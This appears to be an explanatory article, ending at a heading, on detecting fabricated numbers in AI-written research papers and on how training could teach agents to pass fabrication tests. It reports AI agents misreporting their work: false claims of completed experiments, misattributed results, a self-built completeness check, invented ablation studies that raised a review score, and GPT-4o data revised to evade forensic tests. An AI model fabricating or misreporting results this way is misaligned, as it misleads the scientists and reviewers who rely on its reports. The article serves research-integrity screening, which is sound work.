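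The combined test in the anchoring experiment flagged 19 of 39 fabricated sets and 16 of 36 genuine ones, so a flag multiplied the odds of fabrication by only 1.1. Adding better SD tests to the combination raised its AUC to .68 at most, below the .83 of the best SD test alone, because the combination still included weak tests.

Combining the tests worked better for the Stroop data, where several of the ten tests already performed well individually. But the combined p-value was .003 or less for every data set, including the genuine ones, so a low value alone was not evidence of fabrication. The AUC of .96 came from ranking the data sets against one another. This ranking does not require independent tests, because any overlap between the tests affects the genuine sets too.

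When an author has several suspect studies, Hartgerink and colleagues suggest trying many tests on one study and applying only the successful ones to the others. This avoids counting the same coincidence twice, provided the studies are separate. They advise against requiring every test to raise a flag, because invented data can look odd in one respect and ordinary in others.

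## Numbers invented by language models

The psychologists whom Hartgerink and colleagues paid to make up numbers each did so in their own way. Numbers invented by language models might be easier to detect, since a single model can write thousands of papers with the same patterns. To look for these patterns, researchers need papers whose results they know a model invented.

*TAB-AUDIT* provides FabTab, a collection of 1,173 invented papers about language technology and 1,215 papers by human researchers on similar topics. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 976 of the invented papers, and the newer GPT-5.2 wrote the other 197. For each invented paper, the model received abstracts of real papers on one topic and instructions to propose a new study and write it up, including tables of results. No experiments took place, so every result in the invented papers is fabricated.

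People cannot easily spot these tables. Three doctoral students in computer science judged 25 invented and 25 genuine ones, and achieved an AUC of only .66. This figure is rough because only three volunteers took part. They also saw the tables without the surrounding papers.

### Scoring the labels and the digits

The detector in *TAB-AUDIT* relies on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability p to each token (a word, part of a word or a digit) given the tokens before it. For n tokens,

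perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Familiar phrases have a lower perplexity than surprising ones.

A small model from 2019, GPT-2, scores each table twice, once with the numbers masked and once with only the digits left. The reasoning is that a language model can easily copy the usual headings and names of a results table, but has no measurements from which to take the numbers. Invented tables should therefore combine ordinary labels with odd digits. The detector expresses the gap as

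mismatch = ln(1 + digit perplexity − label perplexity)

when the digits have the higher perplexity. Perplexities of 15 and 8, for example, give ln 8, or 2.1.

The detector also uses the table's shape (such as the number of rows and columns) and several measures of the numbers themselves. These are averages for four of them:

| Measure | Human tables | GPT-4o tables |
|---|---|---|
| Rows where one number is roughly the difference between two others | 50% | 24% |
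| Columns in strictly rising or falling order | 19% | 42% |
| Share of numbers equal to the table's most common value | 11% | 20% |
| Decimal places | 1.6 | 1.0 |

*TAB-AUDIT* interprets the first row as a sign of real experiments, because researchers who run them often print two scores and the improvement between them. The next two rows suggest that invented results are too tidy.

For each feature, the detector takes the median over all tables in a paper. This prevents one badly extracted table from deciding the result, but it can also cause the detector to miss a single invented table among several genuine ones. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, turns the medians into a score for the paper.

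### Results for an older and a newer model

The detector was trained only on GPT-4o papers. *TAB-AUDIT* used 51 human papers to set the cut-off so that about 5% of human papers would exceed it. The cut-off therefore depends on two or three of those 51 papers.

| | GPT-4o papers | GPT-5.2 papers |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | .987 | .883 |
| Invented papers flagged | 93.3% | 21.8% |
| Human papers flagged | 5.4% | 5.4% |

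The detector can have an AUC of .883 and still miss nearly four fifths of the invented papers because the AUC compares them with all human papers, including those with very low scores. Most GPT-5.2 papers score higher than a typical human paper but below the cut-off, which only the highest-scoring 5% of human papers exceed.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 100 of which GPT-5.2 fabricated. The detector would catch about 22 of the fabricated papers and also flag 49 honest ones, so 31% of its flags would be right. If GPT-4o had fabricated the 100 papers instead, the detector would catch about 93 of them, and 66% of its flags would be right.

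These rates depend heavily on the set-up. In a second experiment, *TAB-AUDIT* used only the perplexity features and varied both the source of the training papers and the model that scored the tables. Across the combinations, it caught 15% to 90% of the GPT-5.2 papers and flagged 4% to 17% of the human papers. The combination that caught 90% also flagged 15% of the human papers.

These false-positive rates are uncertain. All of them are multiples of 1/47, which suggests that the experiment tested only 47 human papers, so flagging one more or one fewer would change the rate by about two percentage points. One combination, tested in both experiments, caught 17% of the GPT-5.2 papers in the first and 45% in the second, although its false-positive rate was about 6% each time.

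*TAB-AUDIT* also ran the full detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics and flagged 17. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector would have flagged about 73 even if every paper were genuine. It evidently raises fewer false alarms on these published papers than on the recent preprints in FabTab, but nobody knows whether any of the 17 flags is correct, or how many invented papers in this format the detector would miss.

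### Invention or AI authorship?

FabTab leaves two of the four possible kinds of paper empty:

| | Authors ran the experiments | Authors invented the results |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 1,215 papers | None |
| Language models | None | 1,173 papers |

A detector that recognised only how GPT-4o lays out a table would do just as well on this data set as one that recognised invented numbers. *TAB-AUDIT* presents its results as evidence of the second, but its own breakdown for the GPT-4o papers points towards the first:

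| Features used | AUC | Invented papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between labels and digits | .637 | 14% |
| All perplexity features | .884 | 37% |
| Measures of the numbers themselves | .950 | 70% |
| Table shape | .963 | 85% |

The mismatch is the weakest of these features, though *TAB-AUDIT* calls it the key one. Its AUC rises to .756 or .794 with other scoring models, still far below that of table shape. Table shape is just the number of rows and columns, which cannot show whether anyone ran an experiment.

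Some of the number measures may also depend on a table's shape. Two different numbers in a column are always in ascending or descending order. By chance, three are in order a third of the time, and six almost never are. The most common value makes up 20% of a table of five different numbers, but 11% of a table of nine. A short row also offers fewer chances for one number to equal the difference between two others. The GPT-4o example in *TAB-AUDIT* has only four numbers, comparing one baseline with one proposed method. If such small tables are typical of GPT-4o, they could explain much of the apparent tidiness.

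Results on the GPT-5.2 papers support this suspicion. With a simpler classifier in place of the random forest, adding table shape and the number measures to the perplexity features raised the detection rate from 37% to 86% on GPT-4o papers but lowered it from 17% to 6% on GPT-5.2 papers. The added features apparently captured patterns specific to GPT-4o rather than a general difference between invented and measured results.

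The invented GPT-5.2 tables that *TAB-AUDIT* prints also pass simple consistency tests. One compares four systems on four language pairs, and all four averages are correct. For example, scores of 54.2, 52.8, 50.9 and 51.6 average 52.4. In another paper, the retrieval and reranking times add up to the totals, and a later table repeats earlier scores exactly. Every column of scores in the first table rises steadily from the baseline to the proposed method, but honest authors often list their systems in that order too.

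A fairer test would have the same model write up real experiments from their logs and also invent results for the same tables. Until someone tries this, a flag from the detector may mean only that a model formatted the table. That would be a serious problem for screening the work of AI agents, since the detector could flag an agent that ran every experiment properly just for its table layout. It could also flag human researchers who ask a chatbot to tidy their tables.

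### Favourite numbers

Number habits that researchers have measured in language models outside results tables might provide a more specific mark. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) studied how 18 families of open models respond to requests for a random whole number, calculating the probability of every answer instead of sampling replies. For 15 families, Ansari could compare the base model, trained only to continue text, with the version later tuned to follow instructions. Tuning made the answers less evenly spread in all 15.

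When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the base version of Google's gemma-3-4b gave 17 about as often as expected by chance, while the tuned version gave it with a probability of .9996. When the range was 1 to 100, tuned models almost never answered with 1, 100 or a multiple of 10. None of these studies tested whether tuned models also avoid round numbers when they invent survey data. If they do, the result could resemble the car-mileage file, where the lack of rounding was a warning sign.

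The most frequent numbers differ too much between models to serve as a common signature. For the range 1 to 30, they include 14, 15, 17, 23 and 25, and a base model's most frequent number does not predict that of its tuned version. Even closely related models differ. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) report that Qwen3-4B gave 17 with probability .79, while the larger Qwen3-8B gave either 15 (.53) or 17 (.47). When they extended the range to 40, only 2% of Qwen3-4B's replies were 17. Switching off a single neuron raised this to 77%.

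In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) collected 75,600 replies from six models in seven languages and found that the language of the request also changed the answers. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, prints its reasoning, which in more than 60% of cases included a proposal to use a random-number function in Python. The model had no way to run code, yet it often presented a fabricated number as the function's output.

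Models also struggle to produce a column of realistic random values. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 standard distributions. When a model wrote all 1,000 in one answer, the median model produced an acceptable sample for one distribution and the best model for six. When it produced each number in a separate conversation, ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution. Smaller samples can conceal the same faults, as Zhao and colleagues note, so a results table with 20 or 30 entries would seldom be enough to reveal them.

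First-digit tests are unlikely to detect numbers invented by language models. *Benford's Curse* (2025) gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained all digits equally often, but the models' answers contained small digits more often. Benford's law also predicts more small first digits, so a first-digit test could easily pass invented numbers, as it passed those of Diekmann's students. Later digits may be more useful. An early analysis of a GPT-4 data set, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, found uneven second and third digits, though it also found simpler faults, such as operations at weekends and no missing values.

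### Too little variation

The best-documented pattern in numbers invented by language models is that simulated answers vary too little when researchers use the models as stand-ins for survey respondents. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) calls this a consistent finding.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured the shortfall in four collections of survey answers. For a typical question, the model's SD was 63%, 58% and 49% of the human SD in three collections. It was 99% in the fourth, a US election survey with only four usable questions.

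Giving a model more information about the respondents does not solve the problem. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then compared its predictions with the person's real answers on 164 new outcomes. The predictions still varied too little. The 63% above comes from the same predictions, so the two studies are not independent evidence. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that simulated answers to a survey about trust in health care bunched around the middle of the scale. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), models simulating an experiment on buying instant noodles in Korea matched the average preferences reasonably well but missed the spread of quantities, including the unusually large purchases.

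The shortfall in variation depends on the model, its settings and the prompt. Only two of the five models in *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) gave considerably varied answers to a questionnaire. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), three chatbots gave more varied answers when the prompt included interview material or researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. The answers still varied much less than human ones.

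Suppose a model simulated the fifty ratings in the coffee experiment with the right means but only 63% of the human spread. The coffee group's SD would fall from 1.22 to 0.77, and the smaller SDs would raise the t value from 2.37 to 3.75, making the drink's effect seem much stronger. Exaggerated effects were also among the clearest signs of human fabrication in the studies by Hartgerink and Crone.

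An SD of 0.77 is possible, so only a plausibility test could flag it, and the reader would need to know how much people's answers to that question usually vary. If the true SD is 1.22, the SD of a sample of 25 typically differs from it by 0.18, which puts 0.77 about two and a half such errors too low. But Ahn and colleagues found that further training on human answers raised the spread of one model's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. That would give an SD of 1.13, well within the range of genuine samples. A 7% shortfall would equal two typical errors only in a sample of about 400 people.

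These studies also had models answer as individual respondents. A model that invents a summary table can write down a standard deviation typical of published papers without simulating any respondents.

Nor is low variation the rule for every kind of invented data. When Zhao and colleagues asked six models to describe people whose heights should have an SD of 10 cm, the actual SDs were between 0.9 and 5.6 cm. But GPT-4o made the opposite mistake when it created 6,166 surgical patients for *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*. The study judged the averages and ranges plausible, yet the averages give the method away:

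| | Range | Midpoint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 18–89 | 53.5 | 53.52 |
| Height (cm) | 150–199 | 174.5 | 174.51 |
| Weight (kg) | 45–149 | 97.0 | 97.43 |
| Length of operation (hours) | 1–12 | 6.5 | 6.46 |

A program that drew every value in the range equally often would produce averages this close to the midpoint. Real heights and weights cluster around typical values, and tall people tend to be heavier. The reported body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) ran from 11.4 to 66.2. Those are the values for someone 199 cm tall who weighs 45 kg and someone 150 cm tall who weighs 149 kg, so the program had apparently drawn height and weight independently. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, likewise found almost no correlation between variables in GPT-4o's clinical data before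 they revised it. Simulated survey respondents, by contrast, can give answers that agree with one another too well.

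## Screening AI-written papers that come without logs

A test for invented numbers is useful only if agents invent their numbers. Two studies from October 2026 compared agents' papers with the code, result files and logs behind them. In the sample of numbers that researchers traced by hand, most of the wrong ones came from a real computation. Readers without those files can only look for signs of such mistakes in the paper itself.

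### What goes wrong in agents' papers

For *Into the Unknown*, Kim and colleagues collected 15 unpublished research ideas from ten scientists, mainly at US national laboratories. Nine agents attempted every idea, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, with an earlier paper's code and data to build on and no time limit. GPT-6-Astra, which was also one of the nine agents, then compared each of the 135 papers with its author's files. Missing a single criterion was enough to fail the integrity check, and 114 papers failed, often for several reasons:

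| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out test data used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

The total depends heavily on the agent and the judge. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12 of them, while the original judge had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's agents. Mismatches between papers and records are evidently common, but 114 is only a rough count of untrustworthy papers.

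Few of the failures look like deliberate fraud. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repeated runs, but the agent had done nine. Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then built its completeness check from the same schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers. They drew 256 from 18 of the papers and looked for the source of each in the agent's files:

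| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Matches the result that the paper describes | 158 |
| Exists in the files, but for something else | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| A setting or an extraction error, not a result | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported results, 47 (89%) were misattributed. The sample contained too many easily traced numbers, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. Some of the other six came from earlier literature, and the agent may have worked out others while writing and never saved them, so the six are not necessarily fabricated.

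In one mix-up, an agent reported 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum method, but the matching entry in its files was a timing of 1.57 seconds. Another agent credited its own method with the baseline's score of 0.9992, and a third reported the result of a single run as the average of three runs.

Two members of the research team labelled the numbers and agreed on 45 of the 48 that both examined. The labels therefore seem reliable, but all 18 papers come from one benchmark in the computational sciences, so the split could differ elsewhere. An earlier evaluation, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), found incorrect or hallucinated numbers in four of seven machine-learning manuscripts but did not count the two kinds separately.

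### How a misattributed number passes

Suppose an agent tests a new method on 500 questions, and its log contains three runs:

| Run | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, old method | 391 | 78.2% |
| Small model, new method | 402 | 80.4% |
| Large model, new method | 431 | 86.2% |

The agent's paper compares the two methods on the small model, but gives the new method's accuracy as 86.2%. This is a possible score for 500 questions, and the reported gain of 8.0 percentage points is correct subtraction. The agent also calculates a significance test from the two percentages:

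z = (.862 − .782) / √(2 × .822 × .178 / 500) = 3.31

where .822 is the average of the two accuracies. The p-value is .0009, which also follows correctly. A gain of eight points is not implausible either, so the paper passes every test. With the right run, the gain would have been 2.2 points, with z = 0.86 and p = .39.

A reader can catch such a swap only if it makes the printed numbers inconsistent with each other. If the agent had copied the wrong accuracy but kept the z of 0.86 from the right comparison, recomputing z would reveal the mismatch. Granularity can occasionally expose a missing run. On a 50-question test, nine runs can average 73.56% but ten can't, because their average must be a multiple of 0.2%. But a single run presented as the average of three always passes this check, because three runs can average any score that one run can. For example, 431 out of 500 is the same as 1,293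 out of 1,500.

### Which tests each kind of paper allows

No published study appears to have run statcheck or GRIM on a collection of AI-written papers, so the tests' sensitivity on such papers is unknown. The closest work tested raw data. For example, Taloni and colleagues looked for signs of fabrication in clinical data sets made by a language model. A reader can still estimate coverage, meaning how many of a paper's numbers the tests can be applied to.

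| Test | Machine-learning paper | Psychology paper | Trial report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing p-values | Seldom possible | Most results in APA format | Where the report gives the test statistic, or means and SDs |
| GRIM and GRIMMER | Accuracies on small test sets | Ratings from small groups | Percentages, counts and small-group scores |
| Rebuilding tables or samples | Precision, recall and F1 | Rating scales | Questionnaire scores |
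| SD and baseline tests | Seldom possible | Several groups on one scale | Baseline table |

A typical machine-learning paper reports accuracies on public benchmarks, whose sizes a reader can look up. Many papers also give a mean and SD over a few runs. GRIMMER applies to these because each run has a whole number of correct answers. Suppose three runs on HumanEval's 164 problems average 81.3%. They must contain 400 correct answers in total, which leaves few possible SDs:

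| SD formula | Possible SDs up to 1.4 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Divide by n − 1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.4 |
| Divide by n | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4 |

By default, NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, divides by n. A checker who does not know which formula the agent used has to accept any value on either list. Between 0.3 and 1.4, that rules out only 0.5 and 1.2.

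Papers like those in *Into the Unknown* allow much less checking because they report energies, errors and other continuous quantities, which have no useful granularity. A reader can still check totals and differences, and compare the text with the tables. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that uses a small language model to look for percentages that do not add up to 100, sample sizes that change between sections, and numbers in the text that contradict a table.

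Consistency tests cover psychology papers best. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), an AI system ran studies with human participants and wrote three manuscripts about them. Expert reviewers found the statistical methods sophisticated but noted occasional problems with statistical reporting, the kind of fault statcheck can find. GRIM helps less if the agent recruits hundreds of people online or measures response times. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* reports that statcheck often misreads the χ symbol and generally does not support non-parametric tests, which make fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. The software in *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) handles some results that statcheck misses by reading tables. If a table gives only an estimate and its standard error, the software divides the estimate by the standard error to approximate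 z and the p-value.

An agent cannot treat patients, so an AI-written trial report either describes data that people collected or is made up. Reviewers can run Carlisle's and Barnett's tests on its baseline table and check that the numbers of patients who joined, dropped out and completed the trial add up. They can also check facts outside the paper, such as whether anyone registered the trial. In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025), reviewers tried 72 candidate checks for the INSPECT-SR checklist on trials from 50 Cochrane reviews of medical evidence to see which were practical.

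### Extracting the numbers

A screener can work in this order:

1. Extract each number with its label, group size, unit and decimal places.
2. Compare the extracted numbers with the paper.
3. Run the consistency tests.
4. Run the plausibility tests.
5. Ask for the data, code and logs.

Consistency tests come before plausibility tests because they can expose mistakes that would distort the plausibility results. For example, if recomputing a t value shows that the authors labeled standard errors as SDs, the screener can correct the label before testing the baseline table. A failed test in step 3 or 4 is also a better reason to ask an author for files than a general suspicion.

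Language models can take over the extraction, but not yet without supervision. Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, compared their system's output with expert labels for published trial reports:

| Item | Correct |
|---|---|
| p-values | 21 of 22 |
| Number of participants | 38 of 46 |
| Means, SDs and other summary statistics | 35 of 46 |
| Confidence intervals | 19 of 30 |
| Percentages and proportions | 10 of 16 |

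Some of these misses may not be true errors, since 88 of the 120 labelled passages with numerical results contained more than one number, which made some labels unclear. The error rates are still worrying for GRIM, which needs both a mean and a group size. If errors in the two were independent, at least one would be wrong in 37% of tests. A wrong input makes the result nearly arbitrary, and with 25 people an arbitrary mean fails 75% of the time. Extraction errors alone would then cause GRIM to flag about 28% of correct means.

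Older models had the same weakness. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, three models extracted 82% to 92% of background details without error, but ChatGPT-4o's rate for outcome data was only 64%.

Models often extract the right number but attach it to the wrong thing. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, asked two models for complete records of statistical results, including the variables, method and effect size. The models almost never got a whole record right. They swapped causes with outcomes and took values from neighbouring analyses. *meta-pipe* (2026) lists similar faults in its own extraction system, such as reading the wrong table or confusing all the patients in a trial with those who completed treatment as planned. An extractor can therefore introduce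 the same misattributions that a screener is looking for.

The obvious safeguard is to look up each extracted number in the paper. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) gives this job to a second model and reminds it that 3.77 and 3.78 are different numbers. This catches mistyped and invented numbers, but a number from the wrong row will usually be in the paper too, so the second model must also confirm the row, column and group size. Using the paper's source file instead of a PDF avoids some errors because table cells keep their positions. At a minimum, a person should reread the inputs behind every flag before contacting anyone. This takes little effort and removes false flags, but it doesn't find real errors that went unflagged because the extractor misread a number.

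### Asking a language model to find the errors

A screener could also give a model the whole paper and ask what is wrong with it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, from faulty statistics to unsupported causal claims. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them for about 30 cents per paper, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure.

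These results compare well with those of human reviewers, who found between a quarter and a third of planted errors in trials that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites, although the errors were different. Some older models did far worse. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), several open models found none of the statistical-reporting errors in four attempts.

Litvak did not measure false positives, which matter more for screening than for peer review. GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors but made 512 comments in total. Some of the other comments may describe real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked. Pooling comments from several models finds more errors but also collects all their false alarms. Agreement among models provides less assurance than their number suggests, because they share blind spots. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that one panel of nine model judges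 was equivalent to about two independent votes.

Arithmetic checks work better when the model finds the numbers and an ordinary program does the calculation, because the program always gives the same answer and anyone can repeat the check by hand. The model's judgment is more useful where no formula applies, such as in deciding whether the claims in an abstract go beyond the results.

### False alarms from many checks

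Automation makes it easy to run dozens of plausibility tests on every paper. Suppose a screener runs 50 independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. The chance that an honest paper gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = .39

If 100 of 1,000 papers were fabricated, the tests would flag about 355 of the other 900. Even if the tests also caught every fabricated paper, only 22% of the flagged papers would be fabricated.

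The Bonferroni correction would lower each test's threshold from 1% to 0.02%, which would bring the overall false-positive rate back to 1% but make each test less sensitive. If a typical fabricated result lies three standard errors from what honest data would give, a one-sided test catches 75% of such results at the 1% threshold and 29% at 0.02%.

A screener could also require several flags. If the tests were independent, 8.9% of honest papers would get at least two flags and 1.4% at least three. But flags in real papers tend to occur together because one error can cause several. If a paper prints a group size of 24 when 25 people took part, about 72% of the group's correct means of whole-number data would fail GRIM, even with lenient rounding. With six such means in the table, this one misprint would produce at least three flags about 94% of the time. A screener should therefore count flags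 that probably share a cause as one.

A correct number always passes a consistency test if the test's assumptions hold, so these tests do not raise alarms by chance, but real, minor mistakes add up. statcheck found an inconsistency in half of the psychology articles it could read. The language-model checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published AI papers, most often in mathematics and formulas. Rejecting every paper with an error would also reject much of the human literature, so it makes more sense to rank errors by whether they change a main conclusion.

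For plausibility tests, the most dependable remedy is to run the whole set on papers known to be sound and choose a cut-off for the paper as a whole. This accounts for overlap between the tests without having to estimate it. Scienceverse, which develops the checking software Metacheck, wants developers to validate automated checks on expert-labelled examples where possible and publish the error rates. The screener also has to fix the list of tests in advance. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) recommend also fixing the list of claims under review, so that nobody can quietly replace a claim with an easier one.

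Too few suitable AI-written papers exist to estimate the tests' false-positive rate precisely. Only 21 papers passed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*. Even if the tests flagged none of them, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 13%. Any cut-off would also need revising for agents trained to pass the tests.

### Asking for the files

After the paper's own numbers, the most useful evidence is whatever files the author can send. Carlisle found false data in 44% of trials with patient-level spreadsheets and 2% of those without. An agent's operator should be able to share files more easily than a hospital can, since most computational work involves no patient data. But agents keep poor records. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 papers came with inadequate files or records, although the instructions had specified what to provide. A missing log is therefore only weak evidence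 that the agent invented a result.

When the files do arrive, searching them for the printed number is not enough. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported results, because most of those numbers appear somewhere in the files. Their program also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result files, and checks that slightly altered numbers would not match equally well. Of the 85 results it certified, 78 were correct. However, it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a failure to certify is weak evidence that a result is unsupported. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised 95% of the traceable results but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

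A screener who receives data and code can also repeat the analysis. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) used language-model agents to reanalyse published studies, with a limit of $5 or 100 messages per attempt. The agents made errors, including two implausible z values of about 31, so a person still has to examine any disagreement. But a rerun can reveal mistakes that can't be detected from the paper alone. In the example with 500 questions, rerunning the new method on the small model would give about 80.4%, not 86.2%.

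## What happens when an author is optimized to pass the tests

Some developers may want agents whose papers raise no flags, and they could use reinforcement learning to train them. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. An agent that loses reward for every flag will learn to produce fewer flags, even without any intent to deceive or any information about the tests.

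### Why selection is enough

Suppose every paper reports ten means for groups of 28 people who gave whole-number ratings. An agent that types arbitrary two-decimal means has a 28% chance of passing GRIM with each one, so all ten pass with a probability of

0.28¹⁰ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million. An agent that runs the experiment and copies its results correctly passes every time. So does an agent that invents the ratings and leaves the averaging to software. A reward for passing therefore wipes out arbitrary numbers very quickly, but it does not favour real experiments over coherent inventions.

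The grader receives only the finished paper, so it cannot distinguish a real experiment from an invented one reported with the same table. Both get the same reward, and so does a coherent table copied from the wrong run.

When passing is all that counts, training leaves the ratio of real experiments to coherent inventions where it was. Usually something else counts as well, such as a significant result. Suppose that real experiments produce one a fifth of the time, that inventions always do, and that each behaviour grows or shrinks in proportion to the reward it earns:

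| Share of papers | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real experiments | 50% | 91% | 67% | 29% |
| Coherent inventions | 1% | 9% | 33% | 71% |
| Arbitrary numbers | 49% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

These proportions are hypothetical, and real training changes a model in smaller steps, but invented experiments become more common relative to real ones whenever their average reward is higher. If sound experiments received the full reward regardless of their results, they would make up 98% of the papers after the first round and remain at that share.

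Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. For a fixed property of an agent's output (counting everything the agent did, not only the paper), the equation reduces to a covariance:

change in the trait's share = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 for an output with the trait and 0 for one without it, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the output's probability. In round 1 of the table, ω is 9.1 for inventions, and its average over all papers is always 1. The covariance is 0.01 × 9.1 − 0.01 = 0.081, which is the rise in the share of inventions from 1% to 9.1%. The equation describes a change after it has happened and can't be used to forecast the next one.

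A trait can spread through training even when it isn't explicitly rewarded. In one experiment, a small model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each accompanied by another person's suggestion, and was rewarded only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect if the training suggestions had been right a quarter of the time or less.

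Selection can only amplify behaviour that already occurs, and some agents already invent results. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) had an automated reviewer comment on their agent's drafts. When the reviewer flagged a lack of ablation studies (experiments that remove part of a method to see what it contributes), the agent often made some up, and the review score rose. The agent wasn't trained on these scores, but training on them would have rewarded the invented results.

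Economists have long known about this problem, which *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) traces to a 1975 article by Steven Kerr about organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another. In the paper's model, agents that take the rewarded action reproduce and the others die out, much as in the table. Agents that learn from experience come to balance finishing a task against following a rule in whatever way their environment rewards. They can also lose a learned rule if later training rewards only finished tasks.

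### What passing demands

An honest author with accurate numbers passes most tests without trying. An author who has run no experiment needs something in its place, and how much depends on the test:

| What a test checks | Examples | What an author without an experiment needs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coherence | statcheck, GRIM, GRIMMER, SPRITE, tests of accuracy and F1 | One set of data, real or invented, from which all the numbers follow |
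| Realistic variation | Similar SDs, baseline tables, last digits | Data that vary about as much as chance would make them |
| Knowledge of the phenomenon | Effect sizes, correlations between variables, people's rounding habits | Familiarity with how real measurements of this kind behave |
| Agreement with outside records | Patient files, logs, trial registrations, repeated runs | Matching records, which someone else may control |

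Arithmetic tests are the easiest to pass, so they should be the first to lose their value as evidence against fabrication. Keeping a whole table consistent by hand takes patience, but software does it easily. Realistic variation is a little harder to produce, though a random number generator seemed to help some fabricators in Hartgerink's anchoring experiment.

Language models are trained on many papers, which should help them pass the third kind of test. Their simulated survey answers still tend to vary less than real people's, but further training on human answers can narrow the gap.

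Checks against outside records are the hardest to pass, provided the author cannot write those records. An agent that can edit a log can make the log match its paper, so the log is no more independent than the paper.

The ranking orders tests by how hard they are to pass with invented results, not by how reliable their flags are. An unusually large effect, for example, may be a real discovery. Except for checks against outside records, the tests that are hardest to pass with invented results are also the ones that genuine results are more likely to fail.

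### Fabricated trials revised to pass

The closest experiment to training an author to pass these tests gave a model instructions rather than rewards, and it tested raw data rather than printed summaries. Taloni and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 12 data sets for three fictional studies comparing treatments for eye diseases. In 304 forensic tests, they found 103 marks of fabrication (33.9%). They then built a custom version of the model with detailed instructions based on these findings and repeated the analysis on 12 new data sets. They found 14 marks in 304 tests (4.6%), and four of the 12 data sets passed as authentic.

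Taloni and colleagues report 29.3% fewer signs of fabrication in the revised data. That figure is the difference in percentage points, and the number of signs fell by 86%. Genuine data fail about one in twenty significance tests at the usual threshold, so the revised data's rate of 4.6% may be close to what real patients' data would produce, although not all of the 304 checks were significance tests.

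Eight of the revised data sets still failed, some because a variable had a suspicious distribution. Before this study, co-author Wjst had argued in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* that credible data sets were much harder to produce than news reports suggested. The eight failures partly support that view, but the data sets date from November 2024, and newer models are considerably more capable.

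The second analysis also repeated the tests that had guided the revision, so it shows how quickly known tests become less effective, but not how the revised data would have done on unfamiliar ones. A summary table should pass the tests more easily than a spreadsheet of patients, because it gives a checker far less to examine. Taloni and colleagues revised their instructions by hand, but training could optimize a model to pass the tests over thousands of rounds.

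### Do models learn to please their graders?

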